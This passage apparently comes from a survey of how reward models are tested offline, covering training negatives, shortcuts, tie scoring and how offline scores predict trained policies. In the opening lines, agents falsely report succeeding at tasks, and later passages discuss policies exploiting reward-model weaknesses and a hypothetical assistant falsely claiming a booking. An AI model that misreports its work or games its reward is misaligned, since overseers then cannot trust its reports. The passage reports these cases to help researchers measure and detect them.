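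Many of the judges' errors came from believing the agent's own account. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge believed it. Another agent was asked to buy cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge counted this as a purchase. Negatives made by random swaps contain no false claims of success, so a test built on them can't show whether a reward model accepts such claims.

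### When the training negatives teach style

The choice of negatives also affects what a reward model learns. With language models, the usual adversarial labels (expert text good, policy text bad) can teach the discriminator to recognise style, because the two kinds of text differ in wording and layout as well as in the quality of their reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar propose a method called R-AIRL that labels the data differently:

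- The positives are expert solutions and those policy solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- The negatives are policy solutions that reach a different answer and corrupted expert solutions.

Both classes now contain policy text and text in the expert's style. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a program corrupts expert solutions by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For medical questions (MedReason) and multi-subject questions (MMLU-Pro), ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible reasoning that leads to wrong answers. The reward model could again use style to separate these negatives from expert solutions, although the expert solutions for these two datasets also came from language models.

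The labels are approximate. A policy solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as positive, and one that goes wrong only in its last line counts as negative throughout.

Fanconi and colleagues tested the changes on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model. "Reranking gain" in the table is the improvement from choosing the solution with the highest average reward instead of a random one.

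| Training labels | Correct on first attempt | Reranking gain (points) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without answer agreement | 31% | 4 | 62% | 8% |
| With answer agreement | 56% | 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Plus changed numbers | 58% | 10 | 78% | 34% |
| Plus exchanged numbers | 56% | 15 | 84% | 27% |
| Plus flipped signs | 56% | 18 | 85% | 31% |

Answer agreement changed the policy most. The corruptions then improved AUC and reranking but left the policy's first-attempt accuracy almost unchanged. Calibration worsened even as separation improved. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with answer agreement and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. The corruptions also reduced the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11. These changes support the claim that the reward model learned style from the original labels, at least for one small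 model on one dataset.

Each row has its own policy, so comparing rows doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward model. If the AUC was computed on that policy's solutions, as in the paper's main reranking test, the test negatives also differ from row to row.

In the main experiments, Fanconi and colleagues trained three versions of the reward model for each language model. The sparse version learned from a label on the last token of a solution (a token is a word or part of a word), the interval version from a label on every fifteenth token, and the dense version from a label on every token. Each table cell gives AUC followed by calibration error, both in percent.

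| Language model | Version | GSM8K | MedReason | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sparse | 69.9 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 15.8 | 70.9 / 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Interval | 70.1 / 7.5 | 71.0 / 9.7 | 68.0 / 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 71.4 / 45.2 | 70.4 / 15.5 | 60.2 / 41.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Sparse | 75.0 / 2.4 | 82.2 / 14.1 | 68.7 / 9.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Interval | 81.8 / 8.7 | 85.1 / 6.5 | 70.8 / 39.7 |
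| Llama3.1-8B | Dense | 75.9 / 27.2 | 86.0 / 10.9 | 60.2 / 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sparse | 84.1 / 6.8 | 73.9 / 11.0 | 86.8 / 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Interval | 78.3 / 13.5 | 74.8 / 3.2 | 84.2 / 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 78.3 / 7.3 | 73.3 / 8.1 | 75.0 / 18.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, all three versions have an AUC of 70% or 71%, but their policies answered 85.8%, 78.8% and 38.4% of the questions correctly. A high calibration error, such as the dense version's 45.2%, doesn't reliably indicate a poor policy. For Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the dense version had a higher calibration error than the interval version but led to a slightly better policy.

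Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat a random choice in 26 of the 27 combinations, by 0.1 to 17.4 points. The largest gain raised the weakest GSM8K policy from 38.4% to 55.7%, still far below the 85.8% that the sparse version's policy reached without reranking.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, is a useful baseline because it needs no reward model. On GSM8K solutions from a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained only by imitation, voting gained 15.6 points with 16 solutions per problem, while choosing by reward gained 8.3 to 11.3. With two solutions, voting gained 0.3 points and choosing by reward gained 5.4 to 6.4.

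Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward can locate an error. They changed one operator or number in correct GSM8K solutions, left the final answer alone, and estimated the error's position from the largest drop in reward between consecutive tokens. The interval version of Llama3.1-8B did best, with 86.1% of its estimates within 7 tokens of the error, 30.1 points above chance. Chance is 56% for this version because it gives one score to each block of 15 tokens. The dense version's 80.6% is more impressive because it is 47.5 points above chance.

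The errors in this test closely resemble the corruptions used in training, which also changed operators and numbers, so the result shows that the reward model can find the kinds of edits it was trained on. For errors that a policy made on its own, the paper gives individual examples but no success rate.

### Discriminator accuracy near 50%

When the negatives come from a policy that is still learning, they change during training. Suppose the discriminator's accuracy at separating expert samples from the booking assistant's replies falls from 90% to 50%. The assistant may now behave like the expert, which was the aim. But unstable training may instead have made the discriminator worse, or the assistant may have found bad replies that the discriminator can't detect.

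Fanconi and colleagues therefore treat a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% as a good sign only if the policy also answers more held-out questions correctly. In some runs, more often with denser rewards, the learned reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell without a lasting improvement in the answers. With R-AIRL's labels, there is also less reason to expect accuracy to end at 50% than in ordinary adversarial training, because the corrupted expert solutions remain wrong however good the policy becomes, and a working discriminator should continue to reject them.

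A tester can narrow down the explanations for a drop in accuracy by scoring a fixed set of the policy's early failures with each new version of the discriminator. If accuracy falls on both the old failures and the new replies, the discriminator has probably deteriorated. If accuracy stays at 90% on the old failures and falls only on the new replies, either the policy has improved or its errors have changed. The tester has to check how many bookings succeed to find out which. Training on old failures as well as new ones makes the discriminator less likely to lose accuracy on the old ones. R-AIRL does this by mixing in samples from the 50 most recent batches.

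### Equally good answers

Tests made only of good-bad pairs can't show whether a reward model gives equally good answers different scores. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

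They propose two measures, each with a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

- discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε), where a is better than b
- specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε), where a and b are equally good

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and almost no specificity. Suppose true quality comes in whole steps, and the reward equals the quality plus random noise between −½ and ½ of a step. The noise is never large enough to reverse the order of a better and a worse answer, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But two equally good answers have different noise, and the chance that their scores lie within ε steps of each other is

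1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)

With a tolerance of 0.1, this is 19%, so four in five pairs of equally good answers would appear to differ in quality.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured both quantities on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several acceptable answers. They set the tolerance to 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. They also tried grouping answers whose scores were probably close and giving each group one score. To estimate how uncertain each score was, they ran the reward model four times with a small random part of the network switched off and measured how much the score varied.

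| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

Without grouping, all four models separate good answers from bad ones more than 93% of the time, but they give different scores to more than half of the pairs labelled equal. All wrong answers to a prompt are labelled as equally bad, so if some are worse than others, a reward model that correctly scores them lower is marked wrong.

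Spurious score differences between equally good answers matter because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whichever answer scores above average. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of which 80% rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" in equally correct answers. The policy hedged more and more and eventually followed instructions less well, though grouping the scores limited this.

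With the four released reward models, grouping improved the policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses. But each comparison had only three runs. In one comparison, a single failed run lowered the average score on a mathematics benchmark from 51.6 to 33.4, and the drop didn't count as significant because the runs varied so much.

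### Checks for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test data but doesn't make a sample good. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found one in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. The chosen responses are reference answers and the rejected ones came from language models, so this is the same confusion of source with quality that R-AIRL is designed to avoid. Lambert and colleagues had themselves warned that formats in this part of the benchmark might contain misleading cues.

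When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, pairwise accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. It would have fallen to zero if the reward model had scored only the format, so content still determined most of the rankings. But at least a fifth of them depended on the format.

The format exchange is one of 28 edits in their benchmark, which also includes paraphrases and typing errors, and none of them should change which response is better. For a reward model trained in the usual way, the edits lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning and from 70.6% to 54.1% on Chat Hard. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the drop on Chat Hard from 16.6 points to 8.7. But this more robust model was less accurate on the unedited Chat Hard pairs (66.4% against 70.6%), so the usual model would have ranked higher on the ordinary test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal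 Rubrics* (2025) uses the same 28 edits to compare methods of training reward models.

Exchanging formats only works for a shortcut that the tester already suspects, but simple baselines can reveal others. Suppose the better response is the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response is 70% accurate, so a reward model's 80% is less impressive than it looks. The tester should then measure accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer and for the rest. If the model is right in 665 of the first 700 pairs but only 135 of the other 300, its accuracy on those 300 is 45%, worse than guessing. Lambert and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by making the chosen responses in RewardBench about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter.

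A response-only baseline is a classifier trained on the responses without their contexts. If it separates the classes well, a reward model could pass the test without using the context. Random swaps can easily create this problem. Suppose 20% of expert actions are requests for a travel date, but the tester draws replacements uniformly from a list of 300 possible actions. Date requests then make up only about 0.3% of the negatives, and a reward model that gives common actions higher scores will do well. Shuffling the expert actions among the contexts avoids this, because every action then occurs equally often in both classes.

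Reporting results for each type of corruption shows which errors the reward model detects. Leaving one type out of training and then testing on it is even more informative. If R-AIRL's reward model could locate flipped signs without having trained on them, that would be better evidence that it detects faulty reasoning and not just traces of a known edit.

Testers can also use negatives of graded severity. RewardBench includes pairs that match a response rated 10 with one rated 1, a 9 with a 2 to 5, and a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. For the booking assistant, a tester could use a repeated date question as a mild error, a premature booking as a serious one and a hotel answer as an obvious one. A reward model that rejects only the hotel answer has probably learned to recognise the topic.

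Lee and colleagues created robot failures by changing instructions and cutting videos short, and they graded these failures. Some of the new instructions were clearly wrong and others were near misses. People checked the test examples. The main measure is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true progress scores on a scale from 1 to 5, so giving a 5 to an attempt that deserves a 1 adds four times as much error as giving it a 2.

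Of the 22 models tested, the two trained on data made by the same procedure as the test examples came first and fourth. Part of their advantage may come from familiarity with the edits. For instance, a cut video may be recognizable because it is shorter, whereas a video of a robot dropping an object often continues to the end. The test also includes real attempts from RoboArena, a separate robot evaluation, so a tester can compare errors on real attempts with errors on relabelled and shortened ones. This comparison matters because the RoboReward model, even after training on these edits, often gave full marks to a robot handling the wrong object.

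## Experiments that train policies and compare them with the offline scores

To test directly whether an offline score predicts a policy's performance, researchers score several reward models offline, train or select a policy with each, and correlate the offline scores with the policies' performance. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. Both range from −1 to 1. The published experiments suggest that pairwise accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well and reinforcement learning results less well, but most compared ten reward models or fewer.

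### Robot-arm policies trained on stored attempts

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison using a simulated robot arm and four tasks, such as putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. Their reward models judged from camera images, at each moment of an attempt, whether the arm had solved the task. The researchers used these judgements to label about 8,000 stored attempts per task, then trained policies on them by offline reinforcement learning.

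To test the reward models, they annotated 59 to 101 attempts per task. Accuracy and recall did not help them choose among the models, which they attribute to class imbalance. An attempt ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps if it never did. If the arm succeeds at step 200, only about 20 of the 220 steps count as solved, so a model that labels every step unsolved is 91% accurate, and one that labels every step solved has perfect recall.

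The loss on held-out data was also unsuitable because many training labels were guesses. Several methods treated every moment of an unlabelled attempt as unsolved, although some of those attempts had succeeded.

Konyushkova and colleagues therefore kept precision, the F-score and AUC-PR (the area under the precision-recall curve). Random scores give an AUC-PR about equal to the share of positives, so with 5% positives the baseline is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the usual AUC.

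Reward models with very high offline scores led to good policies. The clearest case was a method that learned from moment-by-moment labels on only 16 to 47 attempts per task and treated all unlabelled moments as unsolved. Lower scores were harder to interpret. In the insertion task, some reward models scored poorly on all three measures but still led to useful policies. The paper reports that it was hard to predict which reward model would do best, and it plots the correlations for only two of the four tasks.

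The learning algorithm also made a large difference. CRR, the main algorithm in these experiments, imitates the stored actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated future reward. D4PG trains the policy directly to choose actions with a high estimate. With the true reward, D4PG reached reasonable scores in two tasks and scored above zero in the other two. With a learned reward, it failed in all four, while CRR with the same reward stayed close to its true-reward results. Konyushkova and colleagues suspect that CRR is more robust because its policy stays close to imitation, but they didn't test this.

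The same reward model, with the same offline scores, was good enough for CRR but useless for D4PG. This happened even though the conditions should have favoured the offline test, because the reward model only had to score stored attempts from the same dataset as the validation attempts. The 2021 dialogue experiments had a similar reversal between DQN and PPO.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the true reward

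In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model in place of the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 combinations. A copy's accuracy is the share of response pairs from RewardBench that it ranks in the same order as the true reward.

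They optimised a language model against each reward model in two ways: best-of-n with n = 1,280, and PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measured the outcome as

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the copy, and π\* is the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. If the true reward averages 2 at the start, 6 after optimising for the true reward and 5 after optimising for the copy, the outcome is 3/4. A value of 1 means optimising for the copy raised the average true reward as much as optimising for the true reward did, and a negative value means the average true reward fell below its starting level.

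| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Spearman | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall | 0.656 | 0.465 |

The Kendall correlation τ is the easiest correlation to use for choosing between two reward models because, without ties, two rankings agree on (1 + τ) / 2 of all pairs. The more accurate of two reward models therefore had the better outcome in about 83% of pairs for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

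The most accurate copy often failed to give the best policy. For each true reward, Wen and colleagues ranked the policies and took the reciprocal of the rank of the policy obtained with the most accurate copy, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

In a further experiment, they added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.669 with a moderate penalty of 0.05 and 0.484 with no penalty. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and also had no penalty, gave 0.610. The apparent benefit of the penalty may therefore be partly chance, since two estimates for what should be the same condition differ by 0.13.

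### Which test pairs made accuracy more predictive

Wen and colleagues then varied the test data while keeping the same policies. How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended more on where the responses ranked under the true reward than on which language model had written them. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further than best-of-n does, so that more of its responses rank near the top and errors there do more harm.

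For the booking assistant, any ranking should put a hotel answer to a train request last. A developer who plans to use PPO would learn more by comparing "What day are you travelling?" with a slightly worse reply, such as one that also asks for the number of passengers when the user has already given it.

The choice of prompts mattered too. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy in the other categories correlated with it at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO this pattern disappeared, and the correlation between mathematics accuracy and the mathematics outcome fell to 0.15. The authors suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training. As GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, the correlation weakened steadily under PPO but changed less under best-of-n.

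Using more responses per prompt helped a little. The table compares accuracy on two sampled responses per prompt with three measures computed on five.

| Offline measure | Spearman with best-of-n outcome | Spearman with PPO outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation of scores, five responses | 0.664 | 0.680 |
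| Expected calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Calibration error predicted almost nothing, which is unsurprising for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores counts.

Annotating five responses also takes more work than annotating two. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt was usually better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons that annotators would have to make, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant gain for PPO. For best-of-n, none of the sampled test sets in the table matched the 0.753 from the original RewardBench pairs, so the choice of pairs seems to matter at least as much as their number.

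The design has two weaknesses. The ten reward models differ only in randomly flipped labels, whereas real reward models also have systematic errors that a policy can exploit, such as a preference for long answers. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method, so they contain much less information than 90 independent results would.

Wen and colleagues partly addressed the first weakness by testing released reward models. They used each one for best-of-32 sampling on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. Grades rose with RewardBench accuracy, but reward models with similar accuracy again led to noticeably different grades.

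*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that, in question-answering experiments on relevance, factuality and completeness, language models trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with the most accurate ones. This is compatible with a positive correlation between reward model accuracy and language model performance over a wide range of reward models, because the relation can flatten or reverse at the highest accuracies.

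### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues replaced the artificial true reward with human judgement. They used each of nine released reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model generated 16 responses. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and another response of random rank became the rejected one.

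The trained models were then tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and a few unmodified ones. The trained models' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, a 44-point gap means people prefer the best model to the worst about 56% of the time. The unmodified starting model scored 1178, higher than four of the nine models trained from it, but those four differences were within the margin of error.

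A reward model's size did not reliably predict its policy's score. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. The 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2-Reward had slightly higher pairwise accuracy on right and wrong answers than the 7-billion-parameter version (0.63 against 0.60), but its policy scored lower (1173 against 1204), a gap well outside the margin of error.

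Of the 12 offline measures that Frick and colleagues tried, pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the trained policy's score, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. On the data with right and wrong answers, pairwise accuracy and AUC did better than measures based on best-of-32. A reward model's ability to reproduce people's ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with the policy's score. A reward model can get such a ranking right by recognising which language models are good on average, even if it often picks the wrong answer in individual comparisons, which are what the policy learns from.

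They also found that a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt, such as hard prompts or coding, predicted the outcome slightly better than its average result did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation, that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, is reasonable, but an increase from 0.77 to 0.80 with nine models is far too small to support it. The 0.77 is probably somewhat too high as well. They compared seven measures over seven categories of human preference data, and the highest of 49 correlations from the same nine models is usually partly due to luck.

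RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, but this doesn't mean that a higher score is harmful. Frick and colleagues had selected popular models that did well on RewardBench, so the differences in score were small and other differences between the models could easily outweigh them.

DPO also makes the comparison a milder test than PPO would, because the reward model labels a fixed set of responses before training begins and never scores the new behaviour that the policy develops. The authors point out that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation and may need different qualities in a reward model.

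### RewardBench 2, best-of-16 and PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared far more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. Most items in their benchmark have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. To test best-of-n selection, they used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses per prompt, with prompts from seven benchmarks that include mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose from the same 16 responses. Across the reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

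The correlation is high partly because the offline test, which asks the reward model to pick one correct response out of four, is almost the same operation as best-of-n sampling. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the results. Scores in the Focus domain, which tests whether a response answers the question asked, correlated less, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tests that skill directly.

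Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark produced worse policies, so a low score was a rough warning. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version.

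Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this pattern would suggest. These were built on a different language model from the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, so the mismatch arose only in later training. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't remove the gap. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used for PPO.

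Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Switching to another benchmark wouldn't help. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, and the other benchmarks predicted PPO results similarly poorly.

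It is unclear why lineage matters. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The score reported for each reward model comes from the best policy checkpoint found during training across a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed through overoptimisation, the score would reflect only the improvement, which could help explain why so many reward models appeared equally good.

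### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models are language models that write an explanation before they choose between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the explanation helps predict the result of training a policy. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses a bulleted list. A policy trained with this reward model might learn to write lists.

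The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by at most 0.6 points in pairwise accuracy (called "label accuracy" in the paper) on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose in both runs, but the policy's results on separate tasks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

To measure the difference, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then judge whether the reward model's explanation contained the same decisive reasons. They define two measures:

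- spurious correctness = the share of right verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference
- F-Score = the share of all pairs with both a right verdict and matching reasons

The F in this F-Score stands for fidelity, and the metric is unrelated to F1. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B gave the correct verdict for 74.7% of pairs, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its F-Score was 0.747 × 0.41 = 30.6%. Qwen3-14B's F-Score was 0.741 × 0.60 = 44.5%.

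Over all the reward models they used for training, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 with the average performance of the policy, and F-Score had a correlation of 0.947. These numbers suggest that checking the reasons makes a very large difference, but much of the contrast depends on one reward model. The main results give policy averages for six reward models, all from the Qwen3 family. RRM-32B is the seventh. If its policy averaged about 54.8, five of the six published correlations come out exactly, and the sixth comes out at 0.89 instead of 0.924. The correlations without RRM-32B follow from the published averages:

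| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, all seven | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, F-Score still does better on every benchmark, but its lead on HelpSteer3 shrinks from 0.58 to 0.09. The analysis should include RRM-32B, since it may be the kind of reward model that a tester needs to detect, but leaving it out shows how little evidence there is beyond that one case.

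A controlled comparison in the same paper is more convincing. Lai and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models, rewarding one for any correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts with matching reasons. The two models had almost the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the second had a higher F-Score (47.8% versus 40.4%). Policies trained with the first model averaged 57.6, and those trained with the second averaged 59.7. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7.

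Another pair of reward models goes against the pattern. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 against 59.1. The results table doesn't show variation between training runs, so the 0.3 difference may be noise.

F-Score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which supplies both the reference reasons and the judgements. The authors compared its judgements with those of human annotators, but a reward model could still be marked wrong for giving a valid reason that isn't in the reference, because people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. When Gemini 3 Pro served as the reward model, only 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct verdicts failed the check on reasons, which may partly reflect a bias towards its own explanations.

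### How much a correlation from five models says

*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents, has an even higher correlation between offline scores and results in use, 0.981. It comes from five models on 100 tasks. The usual way to find the confidence interval for a correlation r from n models is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

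For r = 0.981, z is 2.32. With five models the standard error is 1 / √2 = 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.94 to 3.71, which corresponds to correlations from 0.73 to 0.999. The relation is probably strong, but five models are too few to distinguish a nearly perfect predictor from a fairly good one. If the correlation had been 0.6, the interval would have run from −0.60 to 0.97, too wide to give much information.

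The same calculation for the other studies gives:

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, label accuracy | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.366 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, F-Score | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
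| *Agent-RewardBench* | 5 | Agent tasks | 0.981 | 0.73 to 0.999 |

Only the first row is precise. The other four intervals all contain the values from 0.73 to 0.88, so the studies don't necessarily disagree. The formula treats the reward models as independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

### Why the correlations differ

Some of the variation comes from how different the reward models are. Suppose that accuracy and policy performance correlate at 0.87 over a wide range of reward models. If a researcher keeps only models from a narrower range, with a third of the original standard deviation in accuracy, and everything else about the relation stays the same, the expected correlation falls to

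(0.87 / 3) / √(1 − 0.87² + (0.87 / 3)²) = 0.51

Malik and colleagues covered a wide range of reward models, including some poor ones they produced by flipping training labels. Frick and colleagues picked strong models, and in Lai and colleagues' work, the seven label accuracies on HelpSteer3 lie within 3.4 points of each other. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained reward models on different amounts of data. These models had very similar accuracies, and the correlation with the best-of-n outcome was much lower than for models of different sizes.

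Developers usually choose from a narrow range of reward models, because nobody considers training a policy with an obviously bad one. A correlation measured over a wide range therefore overstates how much the offline score will help them choose.

The optimisation method also matters. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so the tester can sample the same kind of responses in advance. It also limits how far the selected responses can move from the policy's usual ones. By the standard formula, which Wen and colleagues use, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 6.2 for n = 1,280. PPO without a penalty has no such limit, and the policy may end up producing responses unlike any in the test.

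Reinforcement learning also adds random variation, because two training runs with the same reward model can end differently. Suppose this variation accounts for 30% of the variance in the policies' results. If an offline score's true correlation with policy quality is 0.9, the expected measured correlation would then be only 0.9 × √0.7 ≈ 0.75. Repeating each run and averaging the results would reduce the problem but would require more training.

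Finally, the test has to match the policy and its prompts. Both the results on rewritten prompts, which concern the test set, and those on lineage, which concern how developers built the reward model, point this way. There is only weak evidence that testing on the policy's own responses helps. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, these responses gave the highest correlation for PPO, 0.648 against 0.610 with the original RewardBench responses, but that difference is smaller than the spread of 0.047 between resampled test sets. For best-of-n, they gave a lower correlation than the original responses, 0.644 against 0.753.

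A larger study of reinforcement learning could settle some of these questions, but it would take a lot of compute. If the true correlation is near 0.8, narrowing the confidence interval to 0.67 to 0.88 would require about 50 reward models, each with at least one full training run.

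## Mathematical results on high scores and poor policies

A reward model can do well in an offline test and still lead to a poor policy. It may overrate outputs that the test never sampled, its scores may be too close together to guide training, or selecting for high scores may also select for large errors. Mathematical results show how each of these problems arises, and researchers have proposed offline measures that address some of them.

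### Outputs missing from the test

Suppose one in 10,000 of the booking assistant's replies falsely claims to have booked a ticket, and the reward model scores such replies above all others. A tester randomly draws 7,372 replies, the number of negatives in the 2021 dialogue test, from an early, mostly bad policy as negative samples. The chance that none of them is a false claim is (1 − 1/10,000)^7,372 = 0.48. Even if one appears, it lowers the accuracy by only 0.007 percentage points. But best-of-10,000 sampling draws at least one false claim with probability 0.63, and selects one whenever it does.

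If the tester finds no such error in N random outputs, the 95% upper limit on the error's frequency is about 3/N, which is 4 in 10,000 here. An error that common would spoil 0.6% of best-of-16 selections and 41% of best-of-1,280 selections.

The same problem limits what a low average error can guarantee. Take a task with one output per context, and let ε be the reward model's average absolute error on the test distribution. Let K be the largest factor by which a policy produces any output more often than the test distribution does. The average error on that policy's outputs is then at most Kε. If this holds for both the truly best policy and the policy that maximises the learned reward, three steps bound the regret:

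1. The best policy's learned reward is at most Kε below its true reward.
2. The policy optimised for the learned reward has at least as high a learned reward as the best policy.
3. The optimised policy's true reward is at most Kε below its learned reward.

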